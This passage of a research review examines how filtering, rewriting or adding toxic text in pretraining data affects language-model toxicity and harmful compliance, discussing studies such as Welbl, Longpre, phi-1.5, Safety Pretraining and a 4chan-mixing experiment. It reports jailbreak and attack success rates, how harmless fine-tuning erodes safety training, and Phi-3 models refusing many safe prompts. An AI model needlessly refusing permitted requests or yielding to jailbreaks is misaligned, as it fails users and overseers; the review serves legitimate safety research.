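Filtering also made text other than abuse harder to predict. Welbl and colleagues tested the models on Wikipedia sentences about actors. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about women and men almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans were the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, and their loss rose the most after filtering.

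Filtering also widened the gap between dialects. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in white-aligned English (4.77). African-American English was already rare in C4, appearing in about 0.07% of documents.

The likely cause is Perspective's bias against this dialect and against sentences that name an identity. A strict filter removes a gay man's travel blog along with the abuse directed at him, leaving the model less to learn from. Gehman and colleagues had warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could wrongly remove text by African-American authors. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Dodge and colleagues that word lists also remove a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities.

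The damage could be worse than the loss figures suggest, as Welbl and colleagues show with a short proof about filters on a model's output. Suppose the model writes a text x with probability p(x), and the filter lets it through with probability a(x), which is never below some small number ε. When the filter blocks a text, the model tries again. The combined system then produces x with probability

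p(x) · a(x) / A,

where A is the share of all texts that the filter lets through. Because a(x) is at least ε and A is at most 1, this probability is at least ε · p(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, that is 0.046. So a filter could block 99 out of every 100 texts that mention an actress and hardly affect the loss. The proof doesn't cover filters on training data, but Welbl and colleagues have the same worry about them. A large gap in loss is a sign of bias, and a small one is no guarantee of fairness.

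They also used tweets as prompts. On Perspective's scores, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 72% after tweets in African-American English and 59% after the others. With the strictest filter, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters found similar toxicity after both kinds of tweet, so at least some of the difference comes from the classifier. The raters also rated the filtered model less toxic for both dialects, but with only 100 samples per setting, each drop is less than two standard errors.

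### Twenty-eight models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran a much larger set of experiments. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, varying the age of the corpus, its sources, and the filters for toxicity and quality. They used two corpora: C4, this time without the obscenity filter, and the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including books, code, court filings and research papers.

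The toxicity filters removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. An inverse filter removed the least toxic documents, those scored below 0.06, and another filter used the obscenity list from the original C4. Every model seems to have trained for 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so a model with a smaller corpus trained on each document more often.

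They tested toxic generation straight after pretraining, first with RealToxicityPrompts and then with short prompts about gender, race and religion. The numbers for the second set are much lower because they are the share of all continuations that scored 0.5 or more. They also tuned the models on labelled examples of hateful text to test how well each could learn to recognise it, and on a question-answering dataset to test how well each answered questions from 27 datasets. These are the results for C4, with changes from the unfiltered model in the last two columns.

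| Documents removed | Share kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | 87.8 | 49.6 | 4.8 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 84.3 | 41.9 | 3.9 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 81.1 | 40.3 | 3.1 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 71.3 | 34.8 | 2.4 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
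| Above 0.5 | 76% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 1.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| With a listed word | 79% | 74.7 | 31.8 | 2.3 | −1.8 | not given |

Removing only the most toxic 2% of the corpus did not reduce toxic generation. Each stricter threshold after that lowered it, and toxic generation from non-toxic prompts eventually fell by more than half. Removing the cleanest 8% of C4 instead raised it from 41.8% to 49.6%. Toxic generation fell as filtering became stricter and rose when clean text was removed, which is good evidence that the toxic share of the corpus affects how a base model writes.

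The price was modest. At the 0.3 threshold, question answering dropped by 2.7 points on average. The ability to recognise toxicity dropped by 5.2%, almost all of it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to fool classifiers. On ToxiGen, the same model scored nearly as well as the unfiltered one (90.2 against 91.1). The best recogniser of toxicity was the model trained with the inverse filter. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should leave toxic text in, so that the model can recognise it, and deal with toxic output after pretraining. (Whether that works depends on how toxic pretraining data interacts with later training, which needs experiments of its own.)

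Filtering worked less well on the Pile than on C4. The 0.3 threshold again kept about 60% of the data, but toxicity fell by only 31% averaged over the three measures of toxic generation, compared with 52% on C4. On toxic prompts, it fell only from 88.9% to 78.5%. The weaker effect may be partly because the Pile's documents are 2.4 times as long as C4's on average. Hartmann and colleagues say Perspective now reads only the first 501 characters of a document. If it also did so when the Pile was filtered, the filter would have missed any abuse further down, unless the researchers split the documents first.

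A reported threshold is also a poor guide to how much text was filtered out, because the same threshold can give very different results across studies. Here, the 0.5 filter removed 24% of C4, whereas Welbl and colleagues put only 0.6% of C4 above 0.5. Much of the difference must come from the obscenity list, which alone removes 21% of this version. But even if every page with a listed word scored above 0.5, about 3.6% of the remaining pages would too, six times the share in the earlier study. Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective may explain the rest, or the two teams may have measured the share differently.

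### Quality filters don't remove toxicity

Most developers rely on quality filters rather than toxicity filters. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known models, from BERT to the first Llama. All had some quality filter, but only four had a toxicity filter.

The study tested quality filtering with the classifier Google had used for its PaLM and GLaM models. The classifier scores a document from 0 to 1 by how little it resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, so a high score means low quality. The study tried four thresholds, removing the documents that scored above each one, and also tested an inverse filter that removed the documents rated highest in quality.

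| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 (inverse) | 73% | 86.3 | 44.3 | 4.1 | −3.1 |
| None | 100% | 84.1 | 41.8 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Above 0.975 | 91% | 85.4 | 46.0 | 3.8 | +2.5 |
| Above 0.95 | 84% | 86.3 | 44.0 | 4.2 | +1.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 73% | 85.2 | 44.8 | 4.3 | +1.2 |
| Above 0.7 | 46% | 86.5 | 44.7 | 4.0 | +0.7 |

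Longpre and colleagues report that quality filtering improved question answering but made the models more toxic. All four filtered models scored higher than the unfiltered one on all three measures of toxic generation, even though the strictest filter had removed more than half of C4. Averaged over the three measures, toxic generation rose by 7% to 11%.

Quality filtering can raise the toxic share of a corpus because toxic documents in these corpora had higher quality scores than non-toxic ones. Books are the clearest case, since they are well edited but contain a lot of swearing and sex. Much of what a quality filter discards is harmless, such as adverts and repetitive pages. Suppose 5 pages in 100 are toxic, and the filter removes 27 pages, only one of them toxic. The toxic share then rises from 5% to 5.5% (4 in 73).

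The size of the rise is uncertain, and there may be no rise at all. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all the filtered models share one baseline. On the identity prompts, that baseline scored 3.4, while the unfiltered C4 model in the toxicity experiment scored 3.9. Measured against the toxicity experiment's baseline figures, toxic generation rises by only 3% to 6%. The rise doesn't grow as the filter gets stricter, and the inverse filter also produced one, which is hard to explain if text quality is what matters. An unusually low baseline would make every other model look worse. But none of this suggests that quality filtering lowers toxicity, as people might expect careful curation to do.

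Quality filters have social biases too. Longpre and colleagues cite work by Gururangan and colleagues on the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3. The filter's scores had little to do with whether a text was factual or critically acclaimed, and they tended to be higher for writing from wealthier postcodes.

The gains in performance may also depend on the size of the model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models, if trained for long enough, perform better when supposedly low-quality documents are left in. They even benefited from documents with shuffled words. The paper concerns performance, not toxicity, but if the result holds up, developers of large models will have less reason to use quality filters.

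### Removing books, web pages and Wikipedia

Longpre and colleagues also trained nine models on the Pile with one kind of source missing from each. Toxic generation fell most when they removed books (by 6.2%) or pages linked from Reddit (by 5.2%), each of which made up about 7% of the data. Removing the Common Crawl pages, 27% of the data, lowered it by 2.1%. These sources also improved question answering the most, so the researchers advise keeping them.

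The result for books agrees with GPT-1's high toxicity and with the books' own high toxicity scores. The result for Reddit links has another possible explanation. RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentences from pages linked on Reddit, so a model that was not trained on such pages may write fewer toxic continuations because it is worse at imitating them.

Removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the data, raised toxic generation by 4.2%. That figure is an average over the three measures, and about two thirds of it comes from non-toxic prompts, where the toxicity probability rose from 45.4% to 49.4%. Nearly all the rest comes from the identity prompts, where the score rose from 4.6 to 4.8, well within its margin of error of 0.7. Results on toxic prompts barely changed. Elsewhere the paper reports 44.4% for what seems to be the same unfiltered Pile model, so the baseline is uncertain by about one percentage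 point. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone concludes from it that Wikipedia makes a model less toxic.

### Could something else explain the drop?

The results may be circular, because both studies used Perspective to select the documents and then to score the output. Filtering with the obscenity list is a partial check, since it doesn't involve Perspective and still reduced the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 41.8% to 31.8%. However, Perspective relies heavily on swearwords, so a model trained on text with few of them will get low toxicity scores whether or not it has become less hostile.

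Ngo and colleagues at Cohere tried a different kind of filter. They wrote short slogans typical of racist and nationalist rhetoric. For each document d in their corpus, they took an excerpt from its opening and had a language model compute p(t|d), the probability of slogan t coming next. If the slogan would follow naturally, the document probably shares its outlook. They removed the documents with the highest probabilities, 3.7% of the corpus, and trained models with 355 million weights on the rest. These models had lower maximum toxicity scores from Perspective than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered with a word list alone. Perspective would have kept most of the documents that this filter removed, so the improvement can't simply come from using the same classifier for both filtering and scoring.

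The filter was still imprecise. Eleven of the company's staff read a sample and judged 9% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of those marked for keeping. Of the documents marked for removal, they judged that another 6% discussed or opposed harmful views and 83% were harmless.

Together with the human ratings that Welbl and colleagues collected, this makes it unlikely that circular scoring explains the whole drop, though it could still exaggerate the size of the drop. In one experiment, *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses another classifier, Detoxify, both to filter the data and to score the output, and describes this as the best case for the filter.

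The fall in toxic generation depended on which documents were removed, not on the smaller corpus. The strictest quality filter left 46% of C4 and toxic generation did not fall, while the strictest toxicity filter left 61% and toxic generation fell by half. The effect of corpus size on question answering is less clear. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have done worse because they had less data, but performance improved with the quality filter, which removed even more. Training a model on a random 61% of C4 would show how much of the 2.7-point loss comes from size alone. The *IF-GUIDE* experiment avoids this problem by replacing each removed example with clean text.

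Chance is less of a concern for the main result. On the Pile, the 0.9 filter gave a lower toxicity probability on toxic prompts than the stricter 0.7 filter (80.4% against 83.3%), so a 3-point difference between single runs is weak evidence of a real effect. The drop on C4, from 84.6% to 55.0%, is about ten times as large.

These experiments can't show whether filtering makes a better chatbot, because all the toxicity scores come from base models without instruction tuning or safety training. The gap between Llama 2 Chat and Orca 2 suggests that later training can make a large difference by itself, and it might well outweigh the effect of a filter. The experiments also didn't measure whether models comply with harmful requests. Removing the rudest pages from C4 may leave just as much information about poisons in the training data.

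### Filtering old books and newspapers

Perspective and most similar classifiers were trained on online comments, but Arnett and colleagues needed a filter for Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text in several languages, mostly books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. An existing classifier they tried gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would do no better, since in one set of old newspapers "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal.

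Celadon is a small classifier trained to detect toxic text using ratings from Llama 3.1. Llama rated 2 million passages from 0 to 3 on each of five scales: violence, and bias concerning race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. Celadon was trained on about 640,000 of these ratings. It is 40 times faster than Llama, which makes it practical for a whole corpus.

About 98% of passages score 0 on the disability scale, so a classifier that always gave a 0 would do nearly as well there as Celadon, which matched Llama's rating 98.5% of the time. When all four ratings count equally, Celadon's accuracy on the five scales is between 70% and 75%. Celadon is also only as good as Llama's ratings, and the researchers tuned their instructions to Llama on just 15 hand-labelled passages.

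Public-domain text is scarce, so Arnett and colleagues throw very little away. They add up a passage's five ratings, for a maximum of 15. A passage with a total of 7 or more goes to Llama to be rewritten without the toxicity. One with a total of 4 to 6, or with a single rating of 3 and nothing else, stays in the corpus with a warning that explains what is wrong with it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also proposes rewriting toxic documents instead of deleting them. Both approaches would spare more text by and about minorities than deletion does, provided that the rewriting model doesn't flatten it. But the main part of *Toxicity of the Commons* trains no language model on the treated text, so it provides tools for filtering and no evidence about how much they help. (Pretraining on rewritten text raises questions of its own.)

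### Knowledge is easier to filter out than behaviour

Most developers still filter lightly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that the usual methods are simple rules that exclude certain web addresses or explicit profanity and remove only a little harmful content. Some developers go further. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Beam, a recent language model, filtered sexual and other unsuitable content out of its pretraining corpus. They also trained a separate version of the model for safety and distilled its behaviour into the final one, so Beam's behaviour alone can't show how much the filter contributed.

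Recent research on filtering has turned from rude language to dangerous knowledge, with better results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing documents related to biological threats produced open models that lacked the knowledge and were hard to tamper with afterwards. Filtering doesn't seem to give the same lasting protection against toxicity or harmful compliance. The paper suggests this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small set of documents, so a model that never reads those documents can't easily work the facts out. A model can probably still assemble an insult from ordinary words without having read one. It may also need some understanding of a harmful behaviour to resist it, which it would get from the documents that a filter removes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that filtering seems to work better on broad domains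 of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

This is consistent with the results on C4. Longpre and colleagues measured what a model writes straight after pretraining, while *Deep Ignorance* examines what survives when someone trains an open model further. A filter could halve a base model's toxicity and still offer no protection against a user who fine-tunes the model on a few thousand insults.

A finer filter might remove toxic text with fewer side effects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares removing whole documents with removing only the unwanted tokens, though it tests this on a domain of knowledge rather than on toxic language. Small models trained on the token-filtered text were worse than an unfiltered model at recognising the removed material, but the gap closed as the models grew. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse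 requests in the domain at least as well as the unfiltered model, whereas models trained with whole documents removed applied their refusals poorly to new requests. If toxicity works the same way, a developer could cut an insult out of a long article and keep the rest, and a large enough model would still be able to recognise insults.

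## Pretraining on textbook-style and rewritten text

Besides filtering pages, developers can have a language model write new text for the corpus or rewrite the pages that a filter would drop. Microsoft researchers took the first approach with phi-1.5, a small base model, and concluded that avoiding web text had made it less toxic. Their comparison has too many confounds to establish this, including that a commercial model wrote most of the corpus. A later, better-controlled experiment found that models complied with fewer harmful requests when their corpus included rewritten pages and refusals, while filtering alone didn't help.

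### How Microsoft made the corpus

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, trained phi-1.5 on about 30 billion tokens. They picked 20,000 topics and had a language model write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like passages on them, covering science, daily activities and similar subjects. They included samples of web text in the prompts to make the passages more varied. Another 7 billion tokens came from the corpus of phi-1, an earlier model for writing code. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, describe that corpus as 6 billion tokens of code filtered from the web and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. The filtered code is the only part of phi-1.5's corpus that a language model didn't write.

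Phi-1.5 has 1.3 billion parameters and had no instruction tuning or safety training. On its page for *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Microsoft describes leaving general web pages out of the training data as a way to make the model safer without RLHF, but warns that the model can still produce harmful content.

### Two tests of toxicity

Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke bad answers and graded the responses by hand:

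| Model | Pass | Fail | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 47 | 34 | 4 |
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 54 | 13 |
| Falcon-7B | 19 | 50 | 17 |

(The pass counts for Llama 2 and Falcon, another open model, are 86 minus the other two counts. The counts for phi-1.5 add up to only 85.) Phi-1.5 failed 40% of the prompts, compared with 63% for Llama 2 and 58% for Falcon. It also misunderstood fewer prompts than the others, so confusion doesn't explain its lower failure rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation too, because even the smaller gap, with Falcon, is about 2.5 standard errors if the models' results are independent.

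The second test uses ToxiGen, but the model doesn't write anything. It relies on a safety score that Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023) proposed in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*. They took 6,541 harmful and benign statements about 13 groups, which people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. For each statement, they computed the model's perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is higher for text the model finds less probable. The score is the share of pairs, each with one harmful statement h and one benign statement b, in which

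perplexity(h) / rating(h) > perplexity(b) / rating(b).

A perfect score is 1. Dividing each statement's perplexity by its rating makes the score strict. The GPT-2 models typically had a perplexity of about 39 on harmful statements and 32 on benign ones. If the ratings are 4 and 2, the results are 9.75 and 16, so the pair counts against the model even though it assigned the harmful statement a lower probability. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that a model assigns higher probability to hateful statements than to benign ones.

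A chart in Microsoft Research's *Phi-2*, the announcement of phi-1.5's successor, shows phi-1.5 scoring best on this measure for all 13 groups, with Phi-2 second and the first Llama 7B last. But the score only compares the probabilities of ready-made statements, so it is indirect evidence about what a model writes when prompted.

### What else differed between the models

Phi-1.5 may have benefited from its smaller size. Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B have more than five times as many weights, and Hosseini and colleagues found that safety scores fell as models grew in most model families. The effect was small for GPT-2, whose average score fell from 0.289 for the standard small model to 0.282 for the largest. Li and colleagues could have ruled out size as an explanation in the hand-graded test by including Falcon-RW-1.3B, a web-trained model of about the same size that they used in their reasoning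 tests.

Phi-1.5 does seem milder, but the cause could be the narrow range of topics or the explanatory style of its training text, rather than the lack of toxic pages. Li and colleagues show how three models continued a sentence about an AI that has just become self-aware. In Falcon's continuation, the AI tries to kill people. In Llama 2's, it wonders what it is, while phi-1.5 produced an essay on understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. In another sample, a rude review generated by phi-1.5 only calls a video game a waste of time and money. The textbooks also contained exercises with answers, which Li and colleagues think taught phi-1.5 to follow simple instructions. If so, its pretraining included something like instruction tuning, which the Llama 2 and Falcon base models lacked.

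The grading is another weakness, because the researchers wrote the prompts and judged the answers themselves. They don't mention a second set of graders or hiding which model wrote each answer. Even if they had hidden this, Phi-1.5's lecturing style would have been easy to recognise.

Li and colleagues had also trained two models with the same design as phi-1.5 that could have provided a better comparison, but the hand-graded results include neither. Phi-1.5-web-only learned only from filtered web text and code, while phi-1.5-web learned from about 40% web text, 40% synthetic text and 20% code. Testing the web-only model would have shown whether a model of this size becomes more toxic when its text comes from the web. A comparison with phi-1.5-web would be harder to interpret because that model trained on 300 billion tokens, counting repeats, and phi-1.5 on 150 billion.

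Comparing phi-2 with phi-1.5 can't replace these tests. Phi-2 added web text to the training data and scored lower on ToxiGen, as one would expect if web text raises toxicity, but it also has twice as many weights and trained for much longer.

### Curation or distillation?

In a data summary for phi-1.5, Microsoft (2025) names gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, as the source of the synthetic texts. Phi-1.5 therefore learned from GPT-3.5's output, in the form of textbooks during pretraining rather than chat answers during instruction tuning. GPT-3.5 had already had safety training, so it would rarely put slurs in a textbook, whatever the topic. Phi-1.5's mild output may be due to the researchers' choice of topics, GPT-3.5's safety training or both, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

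An experimenter could separate the teacher's influence from that of the topics and format by having a model without safety training write textbooks on the same 20,000 topics. If a student trained on those books were no more toxic than phi-1.5, the topics and format would explain most of phi-1.5's low toxicity. If the student were clearly more toxic, phi-1.5's low toxicity probably came from its teacher.

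In either case, phi-1.5 is a poor example of distillation passing on toxicity, since it learned mostly from a commercial model's text and did better than two models trained on web text. It still failed 34 prompts, some of which were probably leading, like the report's example of a sentence that begins by calling a group of people inferior. A corpus of textbooks may contain few examples of anyone declining to continue such a sentence.

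### Later phi models had safety training

Phi-2 still relied on its corpus alone. According to the model card, Microsoft's *Phi-2*, the corpus combined synthetic text from GPT-3.5 with web pages that GPT-4 had assessed. The announcement states that Phi-2 behaved better on toxicity and bias than open models that had been through alignment, which includes safety training. The accompanying chart doesn't support this, because its only outside model is Llama-7B, a base model.

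Phi-2 did much worse on tests of harmful compliance. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) compared it with Mistral 7B and the three safety-trained Phi-3 models. The first two columns below come from XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The last two come from simulated conversations in which GPT-4 graded the responses, and show how often a model produced seriously harmful text and how often a jailbreak succeeded. All figures are percentages.

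| Model | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts | Continued harmful text | Gave in to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 15.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 15.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0 | 23.2 | 0.7 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5 | 26.4 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 11.1 |

Phi-2 refused only 3 of the 200 unsafe prompts, and it did about as well as Mistral on harmful continuations and jailbreaks. A low refusal rate is normal for a base model, but if the textbook corpus had made Phi-2 safe in general, Phi-2 should have produced less harmful text than Mistral. The Phi-3 models refused far more requests, including many harmless ones.

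Phi-3 differs from Phi-2 in more than safety training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Haider and colleagues also tested the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds of safety training, using prompts from Microsoft's red team, whose job is to provoke harmful behaviour. Harmful responses fell by 75% on average. The safety training was partly distillation, since the developers had GPT-4 rewrite answers in some of the public safety datasets. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes further rounds of safety training for Phi-4 after the red team found risky behaviours.

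### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison closer to the one that phi-1.5 lacks. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights using the same design and settings, and changed the corpus step by step. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, rather than toxicity.

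The researchers first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and kept the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. They also tried Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer, but it overestimated harm. For example, it gave an article about a student's robotic sunglasses a 4, citing self-harm and radiation.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages scored 1 to 3 and explain why the content was sensitive. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture and the racism behind it to a child. Llama turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. It then turned these dialogues into articles, which the researchers call moral education.

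After pretraining, every version had the same instruction tuning, including safety examples. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to see how well its safety survived harmless training. These are the attack success rates after the maths training:

| Pretraining corpus | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
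| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting every page with any sign of harm did not help, and may have made things worse. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe content it has never seen. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar suggestion. A 5-point rise is weak evidence, though, unless it recurs across repeated training runs. It also doesn't contradict the filtering experiments on C4, which didn't measure compliance.

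The full set of changes to the corpus nearly halved the attack success rate. Moral education lowered it by 5.1 points, less than refusals (8.5) or rewritten pages (10.2), although Maini and colleagues say moral education brought the largest gain. The order of the steps may also matter, since the refusals and the moral education articles came from the same harmful pages and probably taught some of the same things.

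This is also distillation, because a chat model with safety training wrote the new text, including the refusals. The experiment shows that adding this material to the corpus helps, but not whether the benefit comes from the content or from the model that wrote it. As a control, Llama could rewrite harmless pages in the same formats. If that lowered the attack success rate as much as rewriting harmful pages did, the benefit would not come from the explanations of harm.

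### How much safety survived the maths training

Before any instruction tuning, the model with standard pretraining completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. Maini and colleagues report rates near zero for all the models after instruction tuning with safety examples. Later training on harmless maths problems undid much of the standard model's safety training, raising its rate to 38.8%. They say this nearly quadrupled the rate, which implies that it started at about 10% rather than near zero. The version with all the new text lost less of its safety training, ending at 20.0%.

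Maini and colleagues lowered the attack success rate after the maths training to about 8% by also marking harmful text in the corpus. They inserted a special warning token at a random 5% of positions in unsafe passages, so that the model learned to associate the token with harmful content. During generation, a procedure called Safe Beam Search checks how probable the warning token would be after each possible continuation, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and chooses among the rest in the usual way. The rate was about 30% in a model trained with the token only during instruction tuning, so learning it during pretraining seems to matter.

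The token's contribution is hard to separate from other changes. Unlike the other versions, the models pretrained with it also saw examples containing it during instruction tuning. The 8% figure may also depend on Safe Beam Search, which anyone who downloads the weights can switch off.

The new text had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unfiltered web text and 42.9% with all the new text, though maths accuracy fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The paper is inconsistent about whether the new text increased needless refusals. Its introduction mentions a modest increase, but its results section reports none on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

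## Adding toxic forum text to pretraining

Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages before training on them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard (2025) instead added raw posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene language. (They are not the Li and colleagues who made phi-1.5.) Their base models became more toxic, as expected from the filtering experiments. But after preference training, the models trained on 4chan posts were much less toxic than the one trained without them. The evidence for Li and colleagues' explanation of this reversal is weaker than the evidence for the reversal itself.

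### Why a rare concept might be hard to suppress

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept. A model has to represent far more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap.

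Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i.

Here v(i) is a unit vector in the direction of concept i. The product is the cosine of the angle between two directions, and the formula uses its absolute value because opposite directions also interfere with each other. Suppose three concepts share two dimensions. If their directions lie at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If they lie at 0°, 10° and 95°, the third concept's entanglement drops to 0.09, while that of the other two rises to 0.98.

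When the directions for two concepts overlap, suppressing one also suppresses the other. Moving the activations a distance α against the toxicity direction v also moves them by α(v · u) against any other concept's direction u. If the overlap v · u is 0.8, pushing toxicity down by 10 units pushes the other concept down by 8, but if it is 0.1, the other concept goes down by only 1. Li and colleagues hypothesize that toxicity is so rare in a filtered corpus that it shares its direction with unrelated concepts, and that more toxic examples would separate it from them.

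Li and colleagues tested the effect of rarity on a toy model with four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial sources, each producing four distinct sequences, which made 12 features. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), or 0.43 in this case. They made one source rare, then gradually increased its share, training ten models on each mixture. The rare features started out more entangled than the rest. Their entanglement fell sharply as they became more common, but only towards the average of the other features, about 0.8. The experiment therefore shows that rarity makes entanglement worse, but it doesn't show that a common feature gets a direction of its own.

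### Mixing 4chan into C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on C4 and 4chan posts. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points, training two models on each mixture. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

Because the amount of C4 was fixed, adding 4chan did not displace clean text, but the models with more 4chan also trained on more text overall. Li and colleagues also tested models trained on equal numbers of tokens, but only on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Accuracy was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.1% with 10% and 31.4% with 25%, so the posts had little effect on general knowledge. The models trained with a fixed amount of C4 got better at recognising toxic statements as the share of 4chan rose, which is consistent with Longpre and colleagues'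 finding that filtering out toxic text made models worse at this.

Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements using only a model's activations. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. On average, the probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the model trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More probes also reached unusually high accuracy in the 25% model.

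Higher probe accuracy suggests that the model represents toxicity more clearly, but it doesn't measure entanglement, because a probe can classify well along a direction that overlaps heavily with other concepts. Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only in the toy model, so the central step in their explanation remains untested in a real language model.

They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. But the clean model's list includes "Gay" and the 4chan model's includes "Jews". A model pushed away from such a direction might stop mentioning these groups as well as insulting them. Perspective is biased against sentences that name an identity, so it would probably give the model a lower toxicity score for leaving them out.

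### Toxicity before and after further training

Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets and used Perspective to score the models' continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares models trained with no 4chan data to models trained with 10%.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
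|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without further treatment, the 4chan model was clearly worse. After supervised fine-tuning, in this case ordinary instruction tuning, it was slightly ahead, by about 2 points. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for this lead, so it may be due to chance.

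Direct preference optimization (DPO) made a much bigger difference. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and lowers the loss

−log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/r(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/r(y⁻))]).

Here p is the probability the model gives an answer, r is the probability the starting model gave it, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula has no term for toxicity, so any drop in toxicity has to come from the answer pairs, which Li and colleagues took from UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-rated collection that Zephyr's developers also used.

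On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model's toxicity score after DPO was less than half the clean model's. DPO had barely changed the clean model's score, and *More RLHF, More Trust?* likewise found that preference training had small effects. The 4chan model's lower toxicity came with almost no reduction in general ability, as its loss on ordinary web text after DPO was 2.73, compared with 2.71 for the clean model.

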